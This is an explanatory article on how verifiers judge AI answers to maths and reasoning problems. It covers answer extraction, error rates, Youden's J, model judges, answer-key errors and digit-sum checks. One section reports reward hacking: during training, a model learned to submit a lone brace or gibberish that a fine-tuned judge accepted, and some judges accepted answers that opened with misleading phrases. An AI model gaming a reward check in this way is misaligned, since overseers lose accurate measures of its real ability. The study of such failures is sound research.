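# How AI answers to reasoning problems are checked: reference answers, constraints and worked examples

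## What a verifier does and how its errors are counted

A verifier is a program or model that takes a problem and a proposed answer and either accepts or rejects the answer. Language models answer problems in mathematics, logic and programming far faster than people can read the answers, and some of the answers are wrong, so the people who build and test these models rely on verifiers to sort the right answers from the wrong ones. Learned verifiers in this field began with school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a language model to estimate how likely a written solution was to be right. From 2024, developers increasingly trained models on rewards that ordinary programs compute, a method that *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of language models, named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

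### One puzzle, checked in several ways

A rule rearranges lists of numbers. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. It turns 5, 4 into 4, 5, and it turns 2, 6, 4 into 2, 4, 6. What does it make of 9, 7, 8, 7?

The model or agent that attempts the puzzle is the generator, and each answer it produces is a candidate. Suppose it produces three candidates: "7, 7, 8, 9", "7, 8, 9" and "7, 8, 7, 9". The rule is to sort from smallest to largest, so only "7, 7, 8, 9" is correct. Ground truth is whether a candidate is in fact correct, regardless of the verdict that any key, test or judge returns.

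If the puzzle's author wrote down "7, 7, 8, 9" in advance, that is a reference answer, and a verifier can compare each candidate with it. A set of reference answers is an answer key. Answer keys contain mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems in GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school exercises, had errors serious enough to invalidate them.

Without an answer key, a verifier can still use a constraint, a condition that every correct answer must satisfy. According to the puzzle, the rule rearranges the numbers, so a correct answer has to contain one 9, one 8 and two 7s. A verifier using this constraint rejects "7, 8, 9" and accepts "7, 8, 7, 9".

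The three solved lists in the puzzle are worked examples, which are inputs shown with their correct outputs. To use them, the verifier needs the rule behind a candidate, in a form it can run. If "7, 8, 7, 9" came from the rule "move the first number to the end", that rule reproduces the first two examples but fails on the third, where it gives 6, 4, 2. If "7, 8, 9" came from "sort, and drop repeats", that rule reproduces all three examples, because none of them contains a repeated number. So the worked examples catch "7, 8, 7, 9", which the constraint misses, but miss "7, 8, 9", which the constraint catches.

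A language model can also serve as the verifier, for instance by checking the generator's working for mistakes. It is then called a model judge.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, define a verifier as a function V(x, r) that takes a problem x and a response r drawn by a generator, and returns 1 to accept the response or 0 to reject it. They call a response correct if its final answer equals the true answer. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and their labels counted those solutions as correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, point out that anyone who cares about valid reasoning has to count the same solutions as wrong. Researchers have to decide how to treat these solutions before they can count a verifier's errors.

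### What verifiers are for

Verifiers do four jobs. The most familiar is scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of problems developers use to compare models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a short program used to score its mathematics answers. The program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response, rounds numbers where necessary, parses algebraic expressions, and tests whether the result equals the reference answer.

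A verifier can also choose among candidates. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. Strictly speaking, this is ranking, which *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. In practice, ranking scores can easily be used for verification by adding a cut-off.

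A verifier's third job is to give the reward in reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. In *Tulu 3*, the reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. Half of the 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems, for which a program compared the extracted answer with the reference answer. The other half were instructions with constraints, and each constraint had its own small checking program.

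Finally, a verifier can tell an agent when to stop. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading what comes back, and something has to end the loop. Often that something is no check at all. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) includes a survey of seventeen agent frameworks. In one of them, CAMEL, the loop ends when a set phrase announcing completion turns up in a message, and in the Claude Agent SDK it ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, handed the decision to a program instead. The agent proposes to finish, the program checks every claimed value against the log of tool results, and it returns COMPLETE or CONTINUE. On 288 test cases with a planted fault, such as a missing answer or a number altered after retrieval, the program never returned COMPLETE. A rule that trusted the agent's own completion signal did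 so 252 times. (Liu built the faults around the obligations that the program checks, so the zero covers known kinds of fault and no others.)

### Two errors, two rates

A verifier can accept a wrong candidate, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a program that compares text and rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". Researchers mostly call these errors false positives and false negatives, respectively. The names are swapped in papers where "positive" means that the checker found a fault, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

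In a loop of verification and repair, false rejections and false acceptances can lead to each other. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose plan is valid at the start. The verifier falsely rejects it, the repair step breaks it, and the verifier then falsely accepts the broken version.

Each error has a matching rate:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts.
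- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects. One minus this is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong candidates that it accepts.

A description of a verifier needs the counts of both kinds of error. A stopping rule that always returned CONTINUE would never let an agent stop too early, matching Liu's zero out of 288, but it would be useless. Liu therefore also counted how often the program held back an agent that had finished, which happened in none of the 36 cases in that test.

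Measuring the rates requires candidates whose correctness is already known, or at least judged by a trusted method. Zhou and colleagues took eight responses per problem, four correct and four wrong where available, and used a mathematics checker backed by a model judge as ground truth. Any mistake in that ground truth affects the measured rates.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the two rates into one number, but it depends heavily on the proportion of candidates that are correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives an example: if a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90 percent. If a generator is right only 5 percent of the time, a verifier that rejects everything scores 95 percent.

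The distortion also affects judges that can detect violations. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. B has the higher accuracy, 90 percent to A's 85, because responses that broke no rule were so common that B's 64 fewer false alarms outweighed its 16 additional misses.

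Collot and colleagues recommend J, a number that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests:

J = TPR + TNR − 1 = TPR − FPR

J is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct candidates minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin has J = 0, whatever the mix of candidates. If J is negative, the opposite of each verdict would be a better guide. Many papers report balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so carries the same information. Judge A scores higher than Judge B on both measures, with a J of 0.61 to 0.49 and a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.75.

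When a verifier scores a benchmark, the average difference it reports between two models is their true difference multiplied by J. A model with true accuracy x gets an average score of TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x), and the constant part, FPR, cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong responses and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. This judge inflates the score of any model whose true accuracy is below 75 percent and deflates the score of any model above that. Its J is 0.6, so on average it reports a true lead of ten points as six.

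J does not show which of the two errors a verifier tends to make. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for agents' tasks. Kimi K3's programs accepted 70.2 percent of valid solutions and rejected 83.2 percent of invalid ones, while GPT-5.6-sol's accepted 56.8 percent and rejected 96.0 percent. Their J values are almost equal, at 0.534 and 0.529, so the two sets of programs would be about equally good for comparing benchmark scores. They can still differ greatly in how reliable an accepted answer is, and measuring that requires another quantity.

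### How many accepted answers are right

Someone who uses a verifier usually sees only the accepted candidates and wants to know what share of them is correct. If the generator's accuracy is p and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, then out of 1,000 candidates, the verifier accepts 90 percent of the 1,000·p correct ones and 20 percent of the 1,000·(1 − p) wrong ones.

| Generator's accuracy p | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
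|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 810 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.30 | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 0.05 | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The general formula divides the accepted correct candidates by all accepted candidates:

share correct = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The verifier is the same in every row. Nearly all the answers it accepts are correct on problems that the generator mostly solves, but four out of five are wrong on problems that the generator almost never solves, because most candidates there are wrong and the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong candidates. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calls the share of accepted answers that are correct the precision ceiling, since drawing more candidates and picking an accepted one at random cannot raise the success rate above it.

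The same result is easier to remember as odds. *Odds Law* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule that acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 for the verifier above. A generator with p = 0.30 starts at odds of 3 to 7 and ends at 13.5 to 7, or 66 percent, as before. With p = 0.05, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to only 4.5 to 19, or about 19 percent.

Two verifiers with equal J can differ in how often the answers they accept are correct. A stricter verifier than the one above, with TPR 0.72 and FPR 0.02, also has J = 0.7, but its factor is 36. At p = 0.05, about 65 percent of the answers it accepts are correct, against 19 percent for the more lenient verifier above. However, it rejects 28 percent of correct candidates, while the lenient one rejects 10 percent. Whether the stricter verifier is the better choice depends on how easily the generator can produce more candidates.

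A verifier's TPR and FPR depend on the kind of problem and on the generator, though the formula treats them as fixed properties of the verifier. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 12 benchmarks. Verifiers accepted correct responses more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, but their success at rejecting wrong responses showed no clear trend with difficulty. So p and TPR tend to fall together on hard problems, and a calculation that uses a TPR measured on easier problems will be too optimistic. Wrong answers from strong generators were also harder to catch than wrong answers from weak ones, so switching to a stronger generator raises both p and FPR.

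### Partial and complete checks

A partial check errs in only one direction by design, because every correct answer passes it but some wrong answers do too. The constraint in the puzzle (one 9, one 8 and two 7s) is a partial check, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR above 0. A candidate that fails it must be wrong, while passing only multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 1/FPR.

A complete check passes every correct answer and no incorrect ones, so J = 1. It can do this without containing the answer. Anyone who knows that the puzzle's rule is sorting can add a second constraint, that no number may be smaller than the one before it. Each constraint alone is a partial check, because the wrong answer "7, 8, 9" satisfies the sorting constraint and the wrong answer "7, 8, 7, 9" satisfies the digit constraint. Together they make a complete check, because only "7, 7, 8, 9" satisfies both.

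How useful a partial check is depends on what it tests. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) covers language models' mathematical formulations of planning problems. Its battery of tests rejected 47.7 percent of 132 formulations with planted faults and none of 60 faithful ones. The 60 came from a pool that had already passed the battery, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The 47.7 percent slightly understates the battery's performance, because 24 of the faults were controls, and without them the figure is 58.3 percent. Taken at face value, the full-set results (TPR 1, FPR 0.523) mean that if 30 percent of a generator's answers were correct, 45 percent of the answers the battery accepted would be. A model judge in the same comparison, DeepSeek-V4-flash, rejected 91.7 percent of the faulty formulations, which would raise that share to about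 80 percent. But it also rejected a fifth of the faithful ones, so its rejection, unlike that of a true partial check, does not prove a formulation wrong.

Rerunning a partial check will not catch the errors it misses. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents' work, points out that fixed programs in general return the same verdict every time and pass anything that is wrong in a way they do not test for.

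Complete checks are rare outside small puzzles. The closest widely used equivalent is the proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal mathematical proof. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle because it accepts no invalid proof, unlike unit tests (short programs that run code on chosen inputs) and model judges, which do accept wrong answers. A proof checker can still run out of time on a valid proof, so its acceptances are reliable but its failures to accept are less conclusive. It also checks a proof only against the formal statement it was given. As Gupta and Joshi note of Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, this leaves open whether the statement captures the intended problem.

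## Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Comparing a model's final answer with a reference answer can fail if the verifier doesn't match equivalent answers that are written differently, or if the reference answer is wrong.

### From a response to a verdict

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The answer key has "0.5", and the model writes half a page of working that ends with "the probability is 1/2". A rule-based verifier, which uses hand-written rules and no language model, must first find the answer in that text. If the answer is in a marked box, the verifier reads the box. Otherwise, it may look for a phrase such as "the answer is", or take the last number in the text, which here is 2.

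*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models trained to compare answers, describes extraction in general terms as collecting every possible answer in the response, scoring each for how well it suits the question, and keeping the highest-scoring one. Long reasoning makes this harder, because a model may give one answer and later replace it with another. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

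The program then normalises the two answers by stripping spaces, dollar signs and final full stops, and rewriting variants of the same notation into one form. Units also need care. If the reference answer is "3 hours", a program that simply deletes the unit words will wrongly reject "180 minutes", because it compares 180 with 3, and wrongly accept "3 minutes".

After normalisation, the simplest test is whether the two strings are identical. "1/2" and "0.5" differ, so a verifier that used only this test would reject a correct answer. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* mentions a grader that marks "4.00" wrong because the key has "4". On *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark about Australian clinical policy, exact matching gave the wrong verdict on eleven items.

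A numerical test converts both answers to decimals, gets 0.5 for each and accepts. Because models round, such tests usually allow a small difference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited a program that tries text, then numbers, then algebra, and whose numerical test allows a difference of one part in 10,000. That tolerance is reasonable for a measured length but not for a count. The program rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by one part in 10,000. This threshold is not visible in the average over all 1,287 tests, in which the program accepted 16 percent of answers.

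Many answers are expressions rather than numbers. For these, the program can subtract one expression from the other and use computer algebra to test whether the difference simplifies to zero. This shows that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1 and that 1/2 equals 0.5.

Sets written in a different order are harder to compare. If the key has {1, 2} and the model answers {2, 1}, the strings differ and there is no single number to compare. The algebra step works only if the program reads the braces as a set, where order doesn't matter. A program that ignored order everywhere would wrongly accept the point (2, 1) for the point (1, 2). In Xin's audit, the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used library from the company Hugging Face, rejected 37.5 percent of 634 equivalent rewrites of sets. The program with the loose tolerance returned no verdict on them.

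Some equivalent answers fail all of these tests. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a trigonometry question whose reference answer is π/4, while the model answered 45°. As bare numbers these are about 0.785 and 45, and only someone who knows that the question asks for an angle can tell that they agree. In another of the paper's examples, the reference answer is the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and the model wrote it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A developer can send such cases to a model judge, which receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and decides only whether the two answers are equivalent.

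### How often the rules reject a correct answer

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. GPT-4o labeled each response as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. At least 98 percent of the answers each verifier accepted were correct on every dataset. Recall, the share of correct answers that a verifier accepted, was lower.

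| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The first four columns are mathematics datasets, and the rules do worst on Skywork-OR1. VERL mostly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write formulas. All three do poorly on general science, where answers are more varied, and even the best of them rejects two out of five correct answers.

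The true positive rate also fell as the generator got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve, with answers that the rules handle badly. If so, rule-based scoring underestimates the best models more than the others, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and another 88 percent, but the verifier accepts 92 percent of the first model's correct answers and 97 percent of the second's. The reported scores are then about 83 and 85 percent, so the weaker model ranks higher.

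To find out which kinds of answer the rules reject, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and tested whether four verifier configurations accepted the rewrites. Any rejection had to be a mistake, so no human judgement was needed. A program that mainly cleans up and compares strings accepted 95.2 percent of the rewrites, the program with the loose tolerance 87.3 percent, Math-Verify in its default LaTeX configuration 79.9 percent, and Math-Verify set to read plain expressions 53.8 percent. The two Math-Verify configurations gave different results on 49.9 percent of pairs, so naming only the library in a paper is not enough to specify how answers were graded.

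Stray spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, caused 93 percent of the failures in the default Math-Verify configuration. For example, it would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. The program that scored 87.3 percent was right about every rewrite it judged, but returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7 percent.

The range from 53.8 to 95.2 percent should be read with care, because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the test sets differ somewhat. Two thousand of the reference answers were synthetic, and without them the range narrows to 57.5 to 88.3 percent. Most importantly, the audit counts every rewrite equally, while models produce some of these forms often and others hardly ever. The figures are therefore useful for locating faults in the programs, but not for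 estimating how many points a model loses.

For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. They collected the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed a popular rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. Two language models then compared each rejected response with the reference answer, and both judged the response correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5 percent. The researchers read 200 of these 87,000 responses and disagreed with the models once. They did not report a similar reading of the other 139,000, so the real number of false rejections could be higher. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the response's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

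The 38.5 percent is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of model-generated responses. The checker probably rejected a much smaller share of the correct answers. Four attempts at 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, the checker accepted roughly 774,000, and the 87,000 false rejections were about a tenth of all the correct answers. That is consistent with the mathematics columns of the table above, and with the 10.4 percent false rejection rate that Gupta and Joshi cite for a rule-based checker on 500 MATH problems.

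### Giving the unresolved cases to a model

Since the rules rarely accept a wrong answer, a natural design is to keep their acceptances and have a model judge recheck the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier. Because the judge can only add acceptances, it corrects false rejections but leaves the rules' false acceptances in place and adds some of its own.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the judge. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face rules alone accepted 87.7 percent of correct answers, and 98.8 percent of the answers they accepted were correct. Adding a small general-purpose reasoning model as the second stage changed these figures to 90.3 and 95.4 percent. This meant somewhat fewer false rejections, but nearly four times the share of wrong answers among those accepted. Using a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model instead improved both figures over the rules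 alone, to 95.8 and 98.9 percent.

Chen and colleagues built xVerify to judge whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer. They define equivalence through a series of operations: repairing small syntax errors, bringing notation into a common form, simplifying the algebra, reconciling units, and comparing any words by meaning. The xVerify models learn to give the verdict from labelled examples rather than carrying out these operations one by one. The examples came from 19 language models' responses to 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled every example twice, and people also labelled all the test examples. The training data also included equivalent rewrites of answers and more than 1,000 ways of presenting a final answer, to keep the models from relying on a fixed format. All the xVerify models, the smallest of which has half a billion parameters, were more than 95 percent accurate, including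 on benchmarks absent from their training.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) independently tests such verifiers. Its main benchmark has 1,000 questions, divided evenly among four types of answer. Each question has a reference answer, one correct response and one wrong response, and at least two people labelled every response. Math-Verify was 83.6 percent accurate on numbers and 72 percent on expressions, but only 19.4 percent on multiple-choice answers and 8.6 percent on free text. The last two figures are oddly low, because a verifier that rejected every response would be right half the time. They would make sense if answers that the program failed to parse counted as errors whether the response was right or wrong. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model acting as judge, was 95.8 percent accurate overall and did nearly as well on text as on numbers.

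The harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, consists of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o, the best judge in the comparison, scored 72.6 percent. Rejecting every response would score 70.9 percent, because 709 of them are wrong. Selecting items this way deliberately puts the five judges at a disadvantage, but GPT-4o was not one of them. Ambiguous cases evidently remained difficult for the judges of 2025 even when they were given the correct answer.

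A reference answer still makes judging a response much easier. When Yan and colleagues withheld it on the main benchmark, the accuracy of one judge, Llama-4-Scout, fell from 90 to 74 percent, because the model had to work out for itself whether the response was right.

### What happens when the comparison supplies the reward

A judge can do well on a fixed set of answers and fail badly once a model trains against it. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using each of several verifiers to supply the reward, and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 41.0 before this training and 55.0 after training with the Hugging Face rules as the reward. When a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked the answers the rules rejected, the score rose to 57.3, but training took 25.7 percent longer.

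They then fine-tuned that judge for verification. As expected, it got better at judging a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, catching 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent. But it was worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o rated correct fell steeply. The model had learned to submit a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepts instead of solving the problems. The best version saved during training scored 55.6, hardly better than with the rules alone.

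The same pattern appeared in general science, where a better verifier can help more because the rules reject so many correct answers. The untrained model scored 36.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training with the rules raised the score to 41.4, and training instead with general-verifier, a different specialised judge, raised it to 45.0. Training with the judge that the model learned to fool lowered it slightly, to 35.9.

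Huang and colleagues then tested the judges with deliberately worthless answers of this kind. General-verifier, which had done well as a reward, accepted 22.1 percent of answers that opened with a phrase designed to mislead it. The larger of the two xVerify models tested accepted no more than about 1 percent in any of the six main categories of attack. A likely reason is that xVerify returns its verdict directly, while the other judges first write out their reasoning, which a misleading answer can steer. In a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

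Even so, a judge that is accurate and resists attacks may not bring a large benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Rules are a sensible default reward wherever they accept most correct answers, and the case for adding a judge is strongest in fields like general science, where they do not.

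### Free answers and multiple choice

Benchmark authors can avoid most of these difficulties by offering a list of choices. The verifier then only has to compare one letter with another. But picking an answer from a list is a different and usually easier task than producing one.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, showed that the choices alone contain clues to the correct answer. They fine-tuned a small model to pick the correct choice without seeing the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it was right 39 percent of the time, where guessing gives 25 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten choices, some of which a language model wrote, it got 41 percent, where guessing gives 10 percent. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two choices per question, it got 83 percent.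 A model taking the test normally doesn't necessarily use these clues, but we can't tell from its score whether it did.

They recommend answer matching instead. The model sees only the question and answers in its own words, and a second model decides whether that answer matches the reference. To compare the two approaches, they graded one model's responses to the hardest MATH problems in several ways. They then measured agreement with ground truth on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right choice on problems it could not solve without the choices. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, a model hundreds of times larger, scored 0.98 as a matcher but 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference.

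Math-Verify supplied the "ground truth" in that experiment, so the 0.97 partly measures how well a small model can reproduce a rule-based checker on answers the checker handles well. Chandak and colleagues provide stronger evidence from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where they graded responses by hand. Recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and switching from multiple choice to matching changed the ranking of several models.

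Removing the answer choices from multiple-choice questions can greatly lower scores. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions with and without the choices. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent without them. Some of that drop may not reflect missing knowledge, because a question such as "which of the following is most likely?" may have several defensible answers when no choices are listed. Chandak and colleagues filtered out questions that did not point to a single answer before grading by hand.

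Matching is also unsuitable for some tasks. If a problem asks for any graph that contains a cycle, infinitely many answers are correct, and comparing a candidate with one reference graph is harder and less informative than checking the candidate for a cycle.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of the methods so far assume that the reference answer is correct. If it is wrong, even a perfect matcher will reject correct answers. Some errors in reference answers are mistakes about the subject, and others are clerical. For example, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an expert review of part of the MMLU benchmark, found questions for which the original source gives B as the answer but MMLU records C.

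EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December 2026 study that used models to look for such errors. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 of them, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63. One disputed question is about the effect on net exports and GDP when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP does not change, which is the textbook answer because GDP counts only domestic production.

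Unanimous disagreement is a good reason to check a key, but it finds only some of the errors. The earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys among these questions. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those wrong keys, so the method would have missed 60 percent of the known errors. Adding the 29 new errors that Yue and Vance found gives at least 114 wrong keys, or about 2 percent of the questions. Agreement among models also does not prove a key wrong. On one billing question in *AusClinBench*, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the primary source.

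Wrong keys on 2 percent of questions matter much more when scoring a strong model than a weak one, for which they hardly matter. If a share k of the keys is wrong and a model's true accuracy is x, its score is about (1 − k)·x, provided its mistakes don't match the wrong keys. Even a perfect model then scores only 1 − k. The next table shows the effect for 10,000 questions, 2 percent of which have a wrong key.

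| True accuracy | Score | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.8% | 4,120 | 120 | 3% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 1,180 | 180 | 15% |
| 98% | 96.0% | 396 | 196 | 49% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 249 | 199 | 80% |

The number of correct answers marked wrong barely changes between the second row and the last, but the number of real mistakes falls as accuracy rises. Nearly every recorded mistake is real for a model that is right 60 percent of the time, but four out of five are correct answers marked wrong for a model that is right 99.5 percent of the time.

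*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the benchmarks' own graders rejected 250 of its answers. Reviewers of the rejected answers blamed the benchmark for 143 of them, the grader for 95 and the model for 12. Removing the 143 faulty questions and crediting the 95 misjudged answers raises the model's score from 50 to 97 percent. That estimate is generous, because the reviewers examined only rejected answers and the model had up to five attempts per question on one of the benchmarks. Even so, the original score greatly understated the model's ability to solve the valid problems.

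Wrong keys distort rankings less than scores, because they lower every model's score in much the same way. On one of the medical benchmarks that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, scores ranged from 67.5 to 94.7 percent, so a few wrong keys could not put the weakest model ahead of the strongest. When the leading models' scores are close, a few wrong keys can decide which model comes first. A single general practitioner wrote all the keys for *AusClinBench*, and as of October 2026 nobody else had reviewed them. If two of the keys that the leading model's answers matched were wrong, that would be enough to change the benchmark's verdict on that model.

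## Testing an answer against known constraints

A verifier can test an answer against a constraint without being able to solve the problem. For example, few people can find the two prime factors of 8,633 in their heads, but most can check a proposed answer of 89 and 97 by multiplying them.

### Rules of thumb

Mathematics and physics teachers teach quick ways to check an answer without knowing the correct one. Suppose a block slides without friction down a slope at an angle θ to the horizontal, and the problem is to find its acceleration. A generator produces four candidates: g sin θ, g cos θ, g tan θ and g sin² θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall.

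Consider four candidate answers for the acceleration of a block sliding down a frictionless slope at angle θ: g sin θ, g cos θ, g tan θ and g sin² θ. Checking the units would reject an answer that had lost the g, but all four of these are accelerations. Checking the sign doesn't rule any out either, since none of them is negative on a slope. On a flat surface (θ = 0) the block should stay where it is, which rules out g cos θ. On a vertical one (θ = 90°) it should fall freely with acceleration g, which rules out g tan θ because it grows without limit as the slope steepens. An upper bound also rules out g tan θ, because no slope can make the block accelerate faster than free fall. The correct answer, g sin θ, passes all of these checks, but so does g sin² θ, which is wrong.

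Parity, whether a number is odd or even, can rule out some wrong answers to counting problems. If each guest at a party counts their own handshakes, every handshake is counted twice, so the total is even. The number of guests with an odd count must therefore also be even, and an answer of seven such guests is wrong regardless of who shook hands with whom.

Substituting an answer back into the problem is often the strongest of these checks. To solve √(x + 6) = x, a model may square both sides and get x = 3 and x = −2. Substituting −2 gives 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so −2 is not a solution. Substitution is a complete check when the question asks for any one solution, but when it asks for all of them, a list that leaves one out still passes.

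### How much a remainder test is worth

Suppose a generator answers that 347 × 268 = 92,996. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 347 add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 5, and those of 268 add up to 16, which leaves 7. Since 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves 8, the correct product must also leave 8. The digits of 92,996 add up to 35, which leaves 8, so the answer passes.

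If wrong products were random numbers, one in nine would leave the right remainder when divided by 9. The test would then have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 1/9, so passing it would multiply the odds that the product is correct by 9. Even odds would become 9 to 1, or 90 percent. A similar test modulo 11, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits, passes one random wrong number in 11. The two tests are independent for random numbers, so passing both would raise even odds to 99 to 1, or 99 percent.

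Real errors are rarely random, though. Swapping two digits leaves their sum unchanged, so a correct product with two digits swapped always passes the modulo 9 test. If every wrong product came from a swap, passing the test would not change the odds that an answer is right. If half came from swaps and the rest were random, the test would let 56 percent of wrong products through, and a pass would raise a 50 percent chance that the answer is right to only 64 percent.

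The test modulo 11 catches any swap of two different neighbouring digits. It misses swaps of digits two places apart, which change the number by a multiple of 99 and so pass both tests. Other checks can catch some of these errors. The last digit must be 6, because 7 × 8 = 56, and the product must lie between 340 × 260 = 88,400 and 350 × 270 = 94,500.

| Answer to 347 × 268 | Modulo 9 | Modulo 11 | Last digit | Bounds |
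|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92,996 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 92,969 (last two digits swapped) | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 99,926 (second and fourth digits swapped) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 92,006 (too small by 990) | pass | pass | pass | pass |

One number in every 990 passes the first three tests, and six such numbers lie within the bounds. With a further test modulo 7, only one number in every 6,930 would pass. The range between the bounds is narrower than that, so 92,996 would be the only number left. Together, the five partial checks would fully verify the answer without anyone doing the multiplication.

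### Checks with a guaranteed error rate

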